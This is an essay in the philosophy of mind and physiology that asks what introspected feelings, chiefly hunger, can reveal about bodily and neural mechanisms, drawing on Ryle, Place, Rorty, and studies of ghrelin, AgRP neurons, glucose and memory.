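# Inferring mechanisms from introspected experience

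## What is being inferred when we go from how a state feels to how it works?

A person who has had only a cup of coffee since seven in the morning feels hungry at one o'clock and concludes that the body is short of food. People reason in much the same way from tiredness and pain, from the sense of having chosen something for a reason, and from the way a perception or a train of thought seems to unfold. In each case, they infer what the body, the brain or the mind is doing from how a state seems from the inside. Philosophers of mind have long argued over what conclusions this kind of evidence can support. The question also matters to physiologists and psychologists, because much of their data consists of what people say about how they feel.

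Many people seem to take this step with hunger. Stevenson, Hill and colleagues, in *Interoceptive hunger, eating attitudes and beliefs*, asked 180 university students, shortly before a main meal, how far they agreed with statements about where hunger comes from. Twenty of the statements tied hunger to the state of the body, for example that being hungry means having low blood sugar, or that craving a certain food means the body is missing certain nutrients. Average agreement with these twenty was 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. That is mild agreement, and the average doesn't show how many students accepted either of the two example statements. The students also agreed, slightly less strongly (4.7), that hunger comes from learning and from surroundings, such as the sight of food they like.

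### Four claims about one feeling

"The body is short of food" is a vague conclusion, and the vagueness makes the inference look safer than it is. At one o'clock the person might have any of these claims in mind:

- I feel hungry.
- Certain hormones and neurons are active. (Levels of ghrelin, for example, a hormone that stimulates appetite, rise before meals.)
- My energy stores are low.
- I lack a particular nutrient, such as iron.

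Introspection covers only the claim about how a state feels. To introspect is to form judgements about one's own current or very recent mental states from the first-person position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) restricts the term to judgements that do not directly concern anything outside the mind. It counts the judgement that one feels as though one's arms were crossed as introspective, but not the judgement that they are in fact crossed. Interoception, despite its similar name, is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as the process by which an empty stomach affects how a person feels.

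The remaining claims are about the body. Those about hormones and neurons describe a mechanism, meaning the bodily, neural or computational parts and operations that produce a state or an action. Those about energy stores and nutrients concern need, meaning what the body requires to stay in working order. A person can have a need without feeling it, as when someone needs iron for months without noticing.

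A person can feel hungry while energy stores are not low. As Stevenson and colleagues point out, the body holds very substantial reserves, so someone who has skipped breakfast can be hungry with most of them intact. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, from which the coffee and the one o'clock hunger come, offers a reason why a body might work like this. An animal in cold air may curl up before its temperature has dropped at all, because the action heads off a loss that would otherwise follow. Matthen, a philosopher, argues that the regulation of energy also looks ahead, with hunger as one of its instruments. If so, hunger can do its job before there is any shortage to report. (The physiology of hunger needs separate treatment; the possibility is enough for now.)

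The nutrient claim is easier to detach. A well-nourished person who misses lunch lacks no vitamin or mineral and feels hungry all the same.

Hunger presumably involves some neural activity, as every feeling does, but the claim is about particular hormones and neurons, which a person can't identify from the feeling. *The Psychobiology of Hunger* (Beaulieu and Blundell, 2020) describes sensations resembling hunger that arise from the taste or thought of food, which some researchers call "hedonic hunger". A person who passes a bakery soon after lunch may sincerely say "I'm hungry", but can't tell from the feeling whether their ghrelin has gone up.

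Beaulieu and Blundell doubt that this state should be called hunger, a word they would reserve for the biological drive. That use of the word is reasonable, but it does not justify the inference from feeling to body. If only feelings with the right bodily origin count as hunger, the person outside the bakery can no longer tell by introspection alone that she is hungry. She can tell only that she feels as if she were, and to conclude that she is hungry she must still infer what is happening in her body. *Human hunger as a memory process* (Stevenson, Yeomans and Francis, 2023) distinguishes three uses of the word "hunger": for the meaning of certain bodily sensations, for the anticipation that food will be good to eat, and for a principle that gives feeding priority over other activities.

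Hunger can still be related to need. Beaulieu and Blundell regard it as expressing a "need state", and they report that people whose bodies use more energy at rest also rate themselves hungrier through the day. This pattern across a group is compatible with one person feeling hungry on a particular afternoon despite having enough energy.

### From the mechanism to the report

A mechanism in the body produces a felt state, the person forms a judgement about that state, and she then gives an introspective report, which is what she says about the state or marks on a form. To infer the mechanism, we reason backward through these steps, from effect to cause. Someone reasoning about her own hunger starts from her judgement, while a researcher has to start from her report, which is one step further from the mechanism.

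Even before a person makes any judgment about a feeling, it may vary with something other than the quantity of interest in the underlying mechanism. Beaulieu and Blundell note that foods with few calories for their weight, such as fruit and vegetables, suppress hunger more than energy-dense foods do. Hunger depends on a meal's weight and volume as well as its energy content, so a person who treated her hunger as a direct measure of calories would be wrong even if she described the feeling perfectly.

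Strictly speaking, mistakes begin when we judge what we are feeling. In *Calibrating Introspection*, Spener (2015) describes someone who reflects too hastily and thinks she is exhausted and low when she is really very hungry. The survey by Stevenson and colleagues helps explain this confusion. The students rated what they feel when hungry on a scale from 1 to 6. A cold, empty sensation scored highest (5.0), followed by fatigue (4.3) and irritability (4.0). The researchers sorted the answers into eleven kinds of hunger sensation and found 82 different combinations of them at more than moderate strength. Two people who both judge "I am hungry" may therefore be using the word for rather different sensations.

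A judgement can also fail to occur. Matthen imagines being so caught up in a difficult paper that he is hungry and unaware of it. Where the failure lies depends on whether a feeling can exist unnoticed, which is disputed. If it can't, he did not feel hungry at all, and the failure lies between the mechanism and the felt state rather than between the felt state and the judgement.

Some philosophers, from Descartes onwards, have held that certain judgements about one's own mind cannot be false. One recent argument is that such a judgement contains the state it is about, so the judgement that I am having an experience of red includes that experience. If the feeling instead causes a separate judgement, something could in principle always interfere between the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This dispute matters less for inferring mechanisms than one might expect, because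 even if a person's judgement about her hunger could not be wrong, it would be a judgement only about her hunger. Her ghrelin, fat reserves and iron would be as uncertain as before.

In the last link, the person reports her private judgement in a form other people can use. Ludwig and Michel (2019) compare introspection to a scientific instrument and argue that researchers rely on its public outcomes, not on private data. In hunger research, the outcome is often a mark on a line, normally 100 millimetres long, with no hunger at one end and the greatest hunger the person can remember at the other. The person has to convert the strength of a feeling into a distance. Because the upper end depends on what each person remembers, someone who once went days without food and someone who has never missed dinner might mark the same feeling at different points. Beaulieu and Blundell advise researchers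 to compare each person with herself under different conditions, because perceptions of hunger vary so much between people.

People may also deliberately alter what they report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for surveys of racial attitudes, where it is hard to tell whether respondents are unaware of their attitudes or would rather not reveal them. A dieter rating her hunger in front of clinic staff could also want to hide how she feels.

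### The hidden premise

Set out in full, the reasoning at one o'clock goes like this:

1. I feel hungry.
2. I would not feel hungry unless my body were short of food.
3. Therefore, my body is short of food.

People normally state the feeling and the conclusion but leave out the premise that connects them. The full argument is that a state feels a certain way, that it would not feel that way unless the mechanism worked a certain way, and that the mechanism therefore works that way. This argument is valid for any state and any mechanism, so someone who accepts the report of the feeling but doubts the conclusion must doubt the unstated premise.

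Inferring from hunger that the body is short of food requires the premise that hunger occurs only when the body is short of food. This is easily confused with its converse, "Whenever my body is short of food, I feel hungry", which may be true but doesn't support the inference, because it allows hunger to occur at other times as well. We therefore have to rule out other causes of the feeling. Stubbs, Finlayson and Blundell (2023), in *Appetite*, describe hunger as under the control of both physiological and psychological cues, many of which people learn in particular surroundings. A person who eats at one o'clock every day could plausibly be hungry then because of the habit.

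Introspection cannot supply the premise either. It yields judgements about the feeling, but the premise concerns a relation between the feeling and something else, and knowing about a relation requires information about both sides. The feeling may not even represent a shortage. On Matthen's account, hunger is simply a desire to eat, which gives a person a reason to eat without her having to derive that reason from another desire. If he is right, a person who treats hunger as a measure of her reserves is adding an interpretation that is not part of the feeling.

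Each conclusion also needs its own version of the premise. "I would not feel hungry unless ghrelin were raised" and "I would not feel hungry unless I lacked iron" are different claims, and evidence for one may not support the other at all. It is easy to confuse them, perhaps because the feeling is the same in both.

The premise as written is very strong, and a sensible person might claim only that she would be much less likely to feel this way if her body were not short of food. The conclusion is then probable rather than certain, and the strength of the case depends on a likelihood ratio, the probability of the feeling if her body is short of food divided by its probability if it is not. The person at one o'clock also has other evidence, since she knows that she has had only coffee for six hours. A friend who knew the same could conclude, without feeling anything, that she had used energy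 and not replaced it. Before crediting the feeling with the conclusion, we would need to know what it adds to this other evidence.

Scepticism about the premise can go too far. Spener considers a diner who gauges her hunger to choose between a large and a small pizza, and thinks it "unduly pessimistic" to deny any significant correlation between feelings of hunger and how hungry people actually are. That seems fair, but the diner needs only a rough guide to how much food will satisfy her, and a feeling could provide that while being a poor guide to her energy stores.

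### The condition, the cause and the form

People use these inferences to learn about different things, and the hidden premise depends on what they want to learn. Often they want to know about the condition a feeling tracks, meaning the condition it actually varies with. For example, someone steps outside on a winter morning, feels cold, and concludes that his body temperature has fallen. He assumes that he would not feel cold unless it had. But the feeling might instead track the temperature of the air on his skin, while the inside of his body is as warm as it was indoors.

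In other cases the question is what caused an action. A woman orders the large pizza and explains that she did so because she was very hungry. She may be right that she was hungry but wrong that hunger was the cause. Spener allows that habit might explain such an order better, since the diner always gets that size and it has always worked out. In that case her hunger would not have caused the order, and even a perfect measurement of it would not show why she ordered as she did. Her explanation relies on the premise that hunger would not have seemed to be her reason unless it had caused her to order the large pizza.

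Finally, a person may infer the form of the underlying process, such as whether it has stages, whether it is fast or slow, or whether it uses anything like pictures or words. A man listening to a friend grasps the meaning of the words at once, with no sense of working anything out, and concludes that understanding speech is a single simple step. His premise is that a process with many steps would have seemed to have many steps. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the detection of phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, is a standard example of mental processing that introspection does not reach. The man can therefore be right about his experience even if the process behind it has many parts. Some would object that his error is deeper than a false premise, because expecting a process to share the features of an experience is a category mistake,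 which means treating something as belonging to the wrong logical type.

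## Is the inference a category error?

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake" and used it to attack the idea that a mind is a second thing attached to a body. Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, the first chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, explained the term with the example of a foreigner visiting Oxford. The visitor sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, then asks where the university is. He expects one more building, but the university is just the way everything he has seen is organized. More searching would not correct his mistake, because he has misunderstood the word "university".

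Ryle thought that clever people make the same mistake in abstract thinking, with words they use correctly in daily life. Someone can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer, but if he starts to think of him as a fellow citizen, he will imagine a person who is strangely hard to meet. According to Ryle, Descartes and later philosophers made this mistake about the mind. They saw that words for thinking and feeling do not describe the mechanical workings of the body, and concluded that these words describe the non-mechanical workings of something else. Ryle accepted that there are mental processes, such as doing long division, but he objected to counting them alongside physical processes, just as it would be wrong to say that a shopper bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves.

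If Ryle is right, a person who wonders what mechanism produces her hunger could be asking a bad question without noticing. To find out whether she is, we need to know what makes something a category mistake, but Ryle offers examples rather than a definition. Even Holth (2001), who wants psychologists to take Ryle more seriously, repeats the complaint in *The Persistence of Category Mistakes in Psychology* that Ryle never made his notion of a category precise.

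Later philosophers have found category mistakes hard to define. Ofra Magidor, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, considers the suggestion that a category mistake attributes to something a property that only things of another category can properly have. If "properly" means "truly", the sentence "Two is odd" would count, because only odd numbers are truly odd. But that sentence is merely false, whereas "The number two is green" seems wrong in a different way and is a much better example.

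Magidor favours explaining the oddness of category mistakes by presupposition, meaning what a speaker takes for granted. Someone who says "George stopped smoking" takes for granted that George used to smoke, and someone who says "The number two is green" takes for granted that the number two has a colour, which hardly anyone accepts. This explains why "The number two isn't green" sounds just as odd, while "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" does not. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is a normal sentence when the speaker is thinking about a pen, and it keeps its meaning when she is thinking about the number two, which counts against the view of many linguists that category mistakes are meaningless.

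On Magidor's view, a critic who calls a sentence a category mistake is pointing to an assumption behind it, which people can revise. She notes that "The priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men, but normal to people who know that some churches ordain women.

### The green after-image

Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), described a mistake that people make about reports of experience in particular, and named it the "phenomenological fallacy". His example was a green after-image, which, as Gusman (2016), in *The Phenomenological Fallacy and Sartre's Illusion of Immanence*, explains, a person can get by looking at a red light and then looking away. A theorist who hears her report might reason like this:

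1. She says that she has a green after-image.
2. So there is something green, and she is describing it.
3. Nothing green in the room matches her description.
4. Nothing in her brain turned green when the after-image appeared.
5. So the green thing must be in some inner place that is neither in the room nor in her brain.

Place thought the mistake was to infer a green object from her report, as though she were describing what is on a private cinema screen. On Place's view, a theorist who dislikes the conclusion and searches the brain more carefully for something green still makes this mistake.

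Place's alternative depends on how people learn to describe experience. A child learns to call grass and leaves green before she learns to talk about how things look to her. When she later says that an after-image is green, she means she is having the sort of experience she normally has when looking at a green patch of light. Her report can be true even if nothing inside or outside her is green.

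Place found the fallacy in the work of Charles Sherrington, an eminent physiologist, though it may look too crude for anyone to commit when written out in steps. Sherrington was struck that we see the sun as a bright disc in the sky, at a distance from us, with no hint that any of this is inside the head. He concluded that there seem to be two series of events, one physical and one mental. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Daniel Dennett makes a similar point about the mistakes Ryle attacked, which he thinks few people can avoid even though everybody can scoff at them.

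We can avoid the fallacy and still learn from the report. Suppose someone says a light is moving when it is actually still. On Place's account, a physiologist can explain this by showing that the process in her brain is the kind that normally occurs when a light really moves. He doesn't have to find anything travelling across her brain. Her report is still a clue to the mechanism, since it suggests which other brain processes this one resembles.

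Many philosophers would now describe the mistake as confusing a state's content with its vehicle. The content is what the state represents, and the vehicle is the physical or computational thing that represents it. The word "elephant" on this page represents a large grey animal, but the word is small and black. Similarly, green is part of the content of the after-image experience, but the brain process that is its vehicle does not have to be green.

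A vehicle can share properties with its content. On most maps, a town that lies north of another is higher on the paper. But we know this because we can look at the paper and compare it with the land. Someone who knew only what the map represented could not tell whether the map was printed on paper or stored as a list of coordinates in a computer.

### Two older warnings

Long before Place, James warned against a related mistake in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He called it the "psychologist's fallacy", in which a psychologist confuses his own point of view with that of the person whose experience he is describing. For example, a physiologist who knows that an empty stomach and a hormone both contribute to hunger might assume that a hungry person can feel the two separately. The physiologist would be reasoning from the mechanism to the experience, which is the reverse of inferring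 the state of the body from hunger.

Edward Titchener, who ran a laboratory based on trained introspection, said that an observer commits the "stimulus error" when he is supposed to describe a sensation but describes its cause instead. *Objectifying the Phenomenal in Experimental Psychology* (Hatfield, 2015) traces the history of this concept. A person makes this error if a researcher asks how her hunger feels and she answers "My stomach is empty." The researcher might then count her answer as evidence that people can feel an empty stomach, although she may only have been remembering that she skipped lunch.

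James and Titchener worried about bad descriptions of experience, but Place's fallacy can occur even when the description is perfect, because it concerns what the theorist infers from it. Titchener wanted observers to keep the stimulus out of their descriptions, but if Place is right, people can describe an experience only by comparing it with experiences of ordinary things. An observer could still partly follow Titchener's advice by saying that a coin looks oval and not that it is round, though she learned the word "oval" from oval objects.

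### Confusions and weak inferences

"Hunger is a lack of nutrients" confuses a signal with what it may signal, like saying that a smoke alarm is a fire. A feeling of hunger can be sharp or dull, but a lack of iron can't. (People who talk about "world hunger" aren't confused, because they use the word to mean the shortage itself.) "Hunger indicates a lack of nutrients" avoids this confusion and is testable, but we have already seen that it is false as a general claim.

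"The image is of something large, so the process is large" treats a property of the image's content as a property of its vehicle, the process that represents that content. Suppose someone imagines a whale and then a shrimp, and concludes that the whale took up more of her brain. She may be right, and an experiment could test whether imagining a whale involves more neurons. But the size of the imagined whale gives her no reason to believe this unless she also knows that the brain uses larger processes to represent larger things. Her mistake is to infer the size of the process from the image's content alone, when it takes experiments to find out whether mental images share any of their layout with the processes behind them.

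"I am hungry, so I probably lack energy" is not a category error. The speaker treats the feeling and the shortage as two different things and takes one as evidence of the other, just as people infer from a wet pavement that it has been raining. It may still be a poor inference. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance that her energy stores are low before we consider her hunger, and that people like her feel hungry 90 per cent of the time when their stores are low and 60 per cent of the time when they are not. The likelihood ratio is then 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, and her hunger raises the chance to only about 27 per cent. If people with adequate stores felt hungry just 9 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 10, and the chance would rise to about 71 per cent. The same inference can therefore be weak or fairly strong without involving any confusion.

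The man who thought that understanding speech was a single step could be making either kind of mistake. If he thinks that a process must have the features of the experience it produces, he is confused in the way Place described. If he means only that a process with many steps would probably feel more laborious, he is wrong about speech, but there's nothing wrong with his logic.

### Can a category mistake refute a theory?

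The main claim of Place's paper was that consciousness is a process in the brain. Many philosophers thought they could reject this without experiments. People can describe their pains without knowing they have brains, and there is no contradiction in saying "She is in pain, but nothing is going on in her brain." It seemed to follow that pains and brain processes are different things.

Place accepted both facts but denied that the conclusion follows. He distinguished two uses of the word "is". It is used to define something in "A square is an equilateral rectangle", and to say what something is made of in "His table is an old packing case". We have to look at the table to know whether the second sentence is true. A man could own a table without owning a packing case, but that doesn't prove that this table is not a packing case. Place thought that "Consciousness is a process in the brain" was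 like the sentence about the table.

Place's closest comparison was with lightning. Lightning is a motion of electric charges, although we never see the charges however carefully we watch a flash, and physicists use quite different methods to detect them. The fact that two things always occur together is not enough to show that they are identical, because the tides go with the phases of the moon and nobody thinks that the tides are the moon's phases. Place argued that we accept an identity when the scientific account directly explains the ordinary observations. Moving charges produce the light that makes people report a flash, whereas the moon moves the sea, and the person measuring the tide observes the sea. Place therefore proposed that consciousness is a brain process if brain processes can explain what people report about their experience.

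A dualist could accept all these explanations and still hold that the experience is something extra accompanying the brain process. But she would then be arguing about which theory best fits the facts, and could no longer reject Place's theory as a confusion.

By the same standard, someone could defend "Hunger is a lack of nutrients" as a scientific hypothesis about what hunger consists of. It would then be false, because a single hungry person who lacks no nutrient would refute it.

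Critics also argued from the logic of identity. If *x* and *y* are the same thing, every property of *x* is a property of *y*. An after-image can be dim and a pain nagging, while a brain process can be swift and be located in space. So if sensations are brain processes, some brain processes must be dim or nagging, and some after-images must be swift. The philosopher James Cornman said that such sentences commit a category mistake. Rorty (1965), in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, set out the resulting dilemma. If defenders of the theory mean strict identity, they are committed to these strange sentences. If they mean something looser, they have to explain how it differs from the correlation between sensations and brain processes that everybody accepts.

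One reply is to reinterpret the reports. J. J. C. Smart suggested that a person who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying that something is going on in her like what goes on when she really sees an orange. Read this way, the report leaves open whether that something is physical, and it doesn't imply that anything in her brain is orange. Rorty doubted that such translations would be close enough to the original, and defended the looser kind of identity instead. He compared "What people now call sensations are brain processes" with "What people used to call demonic possession is a form of psychosis." Nobody thinks the second sentence is false just because psychosis lacks the properties of demons.

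To support the comparison, Rorty imagined a tribe that believes a different demon causes each disease. The tribe's witch-doctors eat sacred mushrooms and then see a fat red demon beside every patient with pneumonia. We tell them that germs cause the disease and that the mushrooms cause hallucinations. A sophisticated witch-doctor replies that we have shown only that demons and germs occur together. Rorty thought that we could not prove him wrong by analysing the word "demon". We could only say that our account of disease is simpler without demons and similar simplifications have served science well. He added that philosophers could rule out an identity in advance only if they knew the categories of every possible language, including languages people might speak after future discoveries.

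The comparison with demons is hard to accept in full because it suggests that people could one day say there are no pains. Rorty admitted that this sounds scandalous, and thought giving up the word "pain" would be far too inconvenient. But one can agree with him about category mistakes without accepting that suggestion. Magidor discusses a dispute about whether a statue is the same thing as the lump of clay that forms it. "The statue is Romanesque" sounds fine, and "The lump of clay is Romanesque" sounds wrong. Someone who thinks the statue and the clay are one object can say that both sentences are true, and that people mistake the oddness of the second for falsity. A defender of Place could say the same about "That brain process is nagging." Its oddness reflects how people talk at present and is weak evidence about what pains are.

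### The charge in a current dispute

The "hard problem" of consciousness, as David Chalmers calls it, is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with any experience at all. Massimo Pigliucci argues in *The Hard Problem is a category mistake* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Figs in Winter, that the problem rests on a confusion between explaining something and doing it. Someone who has read every book about cycling will probably still fall off a bicycle, but this does not show that the books left anything out. Similarly, a chemical account of coffee can be complete without smelling of coffee. Pigliucci holds that a complete account of what happens in the brain when someone sees red will not give the reader the experience of red either, and that this is not a flaw in the account.

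This is a good reply to people who complain that reading neuroscience doesn't tell them what red looks like, but I don't think it answers Chalmers. A book about the physics of cycling can't keep its reader upright, but it can explain how cyclists stay upright. Chalmers wants that sort of explanation from neuroscience. He wants to know why a certain brain process comes with an experience of red rather than another experience or none. He may be wrong to think that this is especially difficult to explain.

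Pigliucci could borrow Place's reply here. Nobody asks why a motion of electric charges in the sky comes with lightning, because it *is* the lightning. If seeing red is a brain process, perhaps there is nothing more to ask about that either. But this reply needs the identity to be true, and Place himself regarded it as a hypothesis for science to test. (Pigliucci also argues that being able to conceive of brain processes without experience is poor evidence that they could occur without it, which is a separate objection to arguments that experience cannot be physical.)

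### What the charge can settle

I doubt that pointing out a category mistake ever settles a dispute that evidence could settle. If two people disagree about whether hunger usually goes with low energy stores, they have to measure both, even after correcting a badly worded claim. When the charge succeeds, it shows only that an argument is bad. Place's criticism of the cinema screen removes one reason for believing that experience is non-physical, but it doesn't show that experience is physical, so he also needed his account of when two sets of observations are of the same event.

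The charge is more useful when further evidence would not help. Holth describes psychologists who measure a person's intelligence with a test and then use that intelligence to explain her answer to one of the questions. Giving her the test again won't improve this explanation, because her "intelligence" is so far only a summary of her answers. Similarly, suppose a researcher sees a man eating, infers that he is hungry, and then says he is eating because he is hungry. She could watch him eat a hundred meals without learning whether hunger is the cause. If she asks him to rate his hunger before the food arrives, she can at least find out whether he eats more on days when he feels hungrier.

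## What does hunger show about what the body needs?

Hunger comes on some hours after a meal and goes away when a person eats. It responds to hormones from the stomach, the gut and body fat, to the time of day, to the smell of food and to what a person remembers eating. Some of these are closely related to how much energy the body has, and others have very little to do with it, so hunger doesn't track the body's energy as directly as a car's fuel gauge tracks the petrol in the tank.

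### How the body produces hunger

Beaulieu and Blundell separate bodily influences on hunger that change slowly from those that rise and fall around meals. The organs and muscles use energy all the time, which creates a constant drive to eat. Fat tissue releases leptin, a hormone that restrains this drive, although its effect seems to weaken in people with a lot of body fat. Ghrelin, a hormone that increases appetite, rises before meals and falls once food arrives, as the gut releases other hormones that temporarily suppress hunger.

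Several of these hormones act on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps regulate the body. The cells are named after agouti-related peptide, one of the substances they release. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons* (So, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains that ghrelin makes these neurons more active, while leptin and insulin make them less active. Fasting raises ghrelin and lowers the other two, so the neurons fire more. Researchers can make a well-fed mouse eat voraciously by switching the neurons on, and can make a mouse stop eating by switching them off.

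The stomach matters too, but its role is less obvious than it may seem. In *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities*, a review of how appetite depends on memory, Stevenson and Boutelle (2024) suggest that children probably have to learn what an empty stomach means. After many meals, a rumbling stomach comes to signal that food of any kind would be rewarding now, and knowing that it is lunchtime can come to signal the same thing. Matthen, by contrast, thinks that a person recognizes an ache as a hunger pang because she already wants to eat. He notes that people often feel hungry at a regular mealtime with no sensation in the stomach. Both accounts could be right on different occasions, and on either one, a person has to interpret what she feels in her stomach.

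Food itself can also make people hungry. The smell of bread may remind someone how good bread tastes, and Stevenson and Boutelle consider this brief revival of the pleasure a form of hunger for bread in particular. According to Matthen, tempting food, the prospect of a sociable meal and the usual hour for lunch all make the body release ghrelin. If so, they produce hunger through the same hormone as a missed meal. Some antipsychotic and diabetes drugs also raise ghrelin and, as a side effect, make people hungry whether or not they need food.

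### Why hunger cannot wait for a shortage

If hunger began only when the body's stored energy ran short, an animal would stay short of energy until it had found food, perhaps caught it, eaten it and digested it.

Stopping a meal at the right time would be even harder using signals about energy alone. Matthen points out that food has to be digested before it can restore the body's stores, so an animal that ate until its stores were full would go on eating for hours and take in far too much. Satiety therefore has to depend partly on signals about eating, which arrive during the meal, and not only on later signals about energy.

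Matthen compares two strategies that evolution might have favoured. An animal following the reactive strategy eats when, and only when, its body needs energy. An animal following the proactive strategy eats to keep its energy stores at a good level. It eats at regular times, takes rich food when it finds some, because it may not find any tomorrow, and joins in when others are sharing. The proactive animal will often feel hungry without any malfunction, even when it has plenty of energy in reserve.

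People seem to mix the two. Matthen describes a 1968 study of airline crews who had flown west across the Atlantic and landed in mid-afternoon. The lighter crew members wanted to eat because they had not eaten for many hours, but the heavier ones did not, because the local time was wrong for a meal. The psychologist Stanley Schachter took findings like this to suggest that heavier people have trouble telling hunger apart from outside cues. Matthen thinks this goes too far, and that the heavier crew members may just have relied more on the clock. Later researchers have also criticized Schachter's work, mainly as an explanation of obesity.

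The point about digestion is hard to dispute, since any system that waited for the stores to fill would overshoot. The claim that evolution selected the proactive strategy is more speculative. Matthen supports it by imagining how the strategy would have helped people who lived with scarcity, which is plausible but not yet evidence that evolution selected it.

### Where hunger follows need

If hunger serves to keep the body supplied with energy, it should still vary to some extent with how much energy the body has. In *Glucose levels are associated with mood*, Kaduk, Kaeber and colleagues (2025) looked for this relation in daily life. For four weeks, 90 healthy adults aged 18 to 34 wore a sensor on the upper arm that tracked the glucose under their skin. Up to twice a day, they rated their hunger from 0 to 100 on a phone. The researchers analysed 4,299 of these assessments.

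Hunger rose as glucose fell. When glucose was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how far readings typically lie from their average), hunger was about 8.4 points lower on a 100-point scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7.5 to 9.4. With so many ratings, this relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small enough that other influences could also affect hunger considerably.

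Blood glucose is also an imperfect measure of what the body needs. It reflects only the fuel in circulation, and when it falls the liver can release more from its stores, so a person with a low reading can still have large reserves. A high reading can also mislead, because people with insulin resistance have plenty of glucose in the blood but use it poorly. Kaduk and colleagues list glucose as only one signal of the body's energy supply, alongside hormones such as ghrelin that they did not track.

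Meals also affect both hunger and glucose. Lunch raises a person's glucose, fills her stomach and leaves her with a memory of eating. Hunger and glucose would therefore move in opposite directions even if hunger depended entirely on the stomach and memory. To test whether glucose itself affects hunger, researchers would have to change people's glucose without feeding them in the ordinary way.

Participants differed in how closely their hunger followed their glucose, and the relation was weaker in people with a higher body mass index. Kaduk and colleagues call the closeness of this relation "interoceptive accuracy". That label is fair if hunger is supposed to track glucose. If it isn't, someone whose hunger depends on the time of day may be no less accurate than anyone else.

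Beaulieu and Blundell present evidence from adults with overweight or obesity who spent a day eating in a laboratory, with a fixed lunch and as much as they wanted at the other meals. Fat-free mass, which includes muscle and the organs, accounted for about 10% of the variation between people in how much they ate (R² = 0.1031), while fat mass accounted for almost none (R² = 0.00004). On average, people ate about 20 kilocalories more for each extra kilogram of fat-free mass.

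This pattern fits the idea that appetite follows the energy the body uses, because fat-free tissue uses much more energy than fat does. It fits badly with the idea that appetite depends on fat reserves, since the people with the most fat should then have eaten the least.

These figures cover only food eaten, not hunger ratings, although, as we saw, people who use more energy at rest also rate themselves hungrier. Beaulieu and Blundell call the association with fat-free mass strong, but it leaves about 90 per cent of the variation unexplained. Nobody in the sample was lean, so we can't infer from the result what happens when fat stores run low. According to Matthen, hunger increases when a person's body fat falls below the amount their body tends to maintain.

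A 1956 study suggests that appetite matches the body's energy needs in physically active people but doesn't fall enough to match the lower needs of sedentary people. As Beaulieu and Blundell recount, researchers interviewed workers at a jute mill in India about their food. Those who did medium to very heavy work, such as the blacksmiths, took in about as much energy as they used. Sedentary workers, such as stallholders and supervisors, took in more than they used and weighed more.

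### Neurons that go quiet before the first bite

AgRP neurons fire more the longer an animal goes without food, but their activity is an imperfect gauge of need because it can drop while the body is still just as short of energy. As Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) describe in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, recordings in awake mice showed that the activity fell within seconds when a mouse saw or smelled food, often before it had taken a bite. Textbooks used to say that the neurons kept firing until a meal had brought the animal's hormones back to normal, but hormones could not have acted so fast.

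The size of the drop does depend on need, since it is larger in hungrier animals and for food with more calories. But So and colleagues also saw the drop when they gave fasted mice a small wooden dowel. It did not happen in mice whose AgRP neurons lacked ghrelin receptors, which suggests that the hormone prepares the neurons to respond to anything that might be food. The drop is therefore more like a forecast of calories than a measurement, and the neurons' activity stays low only if the gut then signals that enough calories have arrived.

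These recordings were puzzling, because neurons that go quiet at the start of a meal don't seem able to make an animal eat it. Chen, Lin and colleagues used light to activate these neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food available, then turned off the light and offered food. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after fasting overnight. Even one minute of light raised the amount they ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and a half-hour delay between the light and the food reduced their eating only modestly. The firing had set off a drive to eat that continued after the firing stopped, even though the mice were not short of energy.

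*Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (Chen, Essner and colleagues, 2019) traced the lasting effect to neuropeptide Y, another substance the neurons release. The researchers switched the light on and off every two minutes while food was available. Ordinary mice ate as much with the light off as with it on, but mice without neuropeptide Y stopped eating within seconds each time the light went off. When the researchers restored neuropeptide Y in the AgRP neurons alone, the mice again kept eating while the light was off.

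None of this shows what a mouse feels. The researchers measured neural activity, food eaten and lever presses, and a mouse can't give an introspective report. They use "hunger" to mean a drive to find and eat food. The mouse might stop feeling hungry as soon as the neurons go quiet but keep eating, or it might feel hungry until the effect of neuropeptide Y wears off, and it would eat the same amount either way.

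It is unclear whether the firing is pleasant. Chen, Lin and colleagues concluded that it is positively reinforcing, meaning that animals tend to repeat whatever causes it, while Kaduk and colleagues cite work linking the same neurons to the unpleasant side of hunger. In people, the smell of cooking often makes hunger stronger. If human AgRP neurons also fire less at that moment, the strength of the feeling can't simply track their firing rate.

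### Eating and remembering

People can say how hungry they are, so experiments on people can show when hunger doesn't match the amount eaten. Brunstrom, Burn and colleagues (2012), in *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans*, gave 100 volunteers a lunch of tomato soup in a bowl with a hidden tube in the bottom. Behind a screen, an experimenter pumped soup into or out of the bowl while the person ate. Half the volunteers saw a 300 ml portion before they started and half saw 500 ml. Half of each group then ate 300 ml and half ate 500 ml. Six other people noticed something odd about the bowl, and the researchers replaced them.

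Right after lunch, the volunteers who had eaten more were less hungry, whichever portion they had seen. Two and three hours later, the amount they had eaten no longer made a detectable difference, but those who had seen the larger portion were less hungry than those who had seen the smaller one. The next day, they also expected the same soup to be more filling.

But the extra 200 ml of soup contained only about 76 kilocalories, so the experiment shows only that memory can outweigh a small difference in energy. Someone who wrongly believed she had eaten a feast would presumably still get hungry before long. Puzzlingly, the volunteers' ratings of fullness did not depend on the portion they had seen. If memory changed their general sense of how much food was inside them, fullness should have changed along with hunger.

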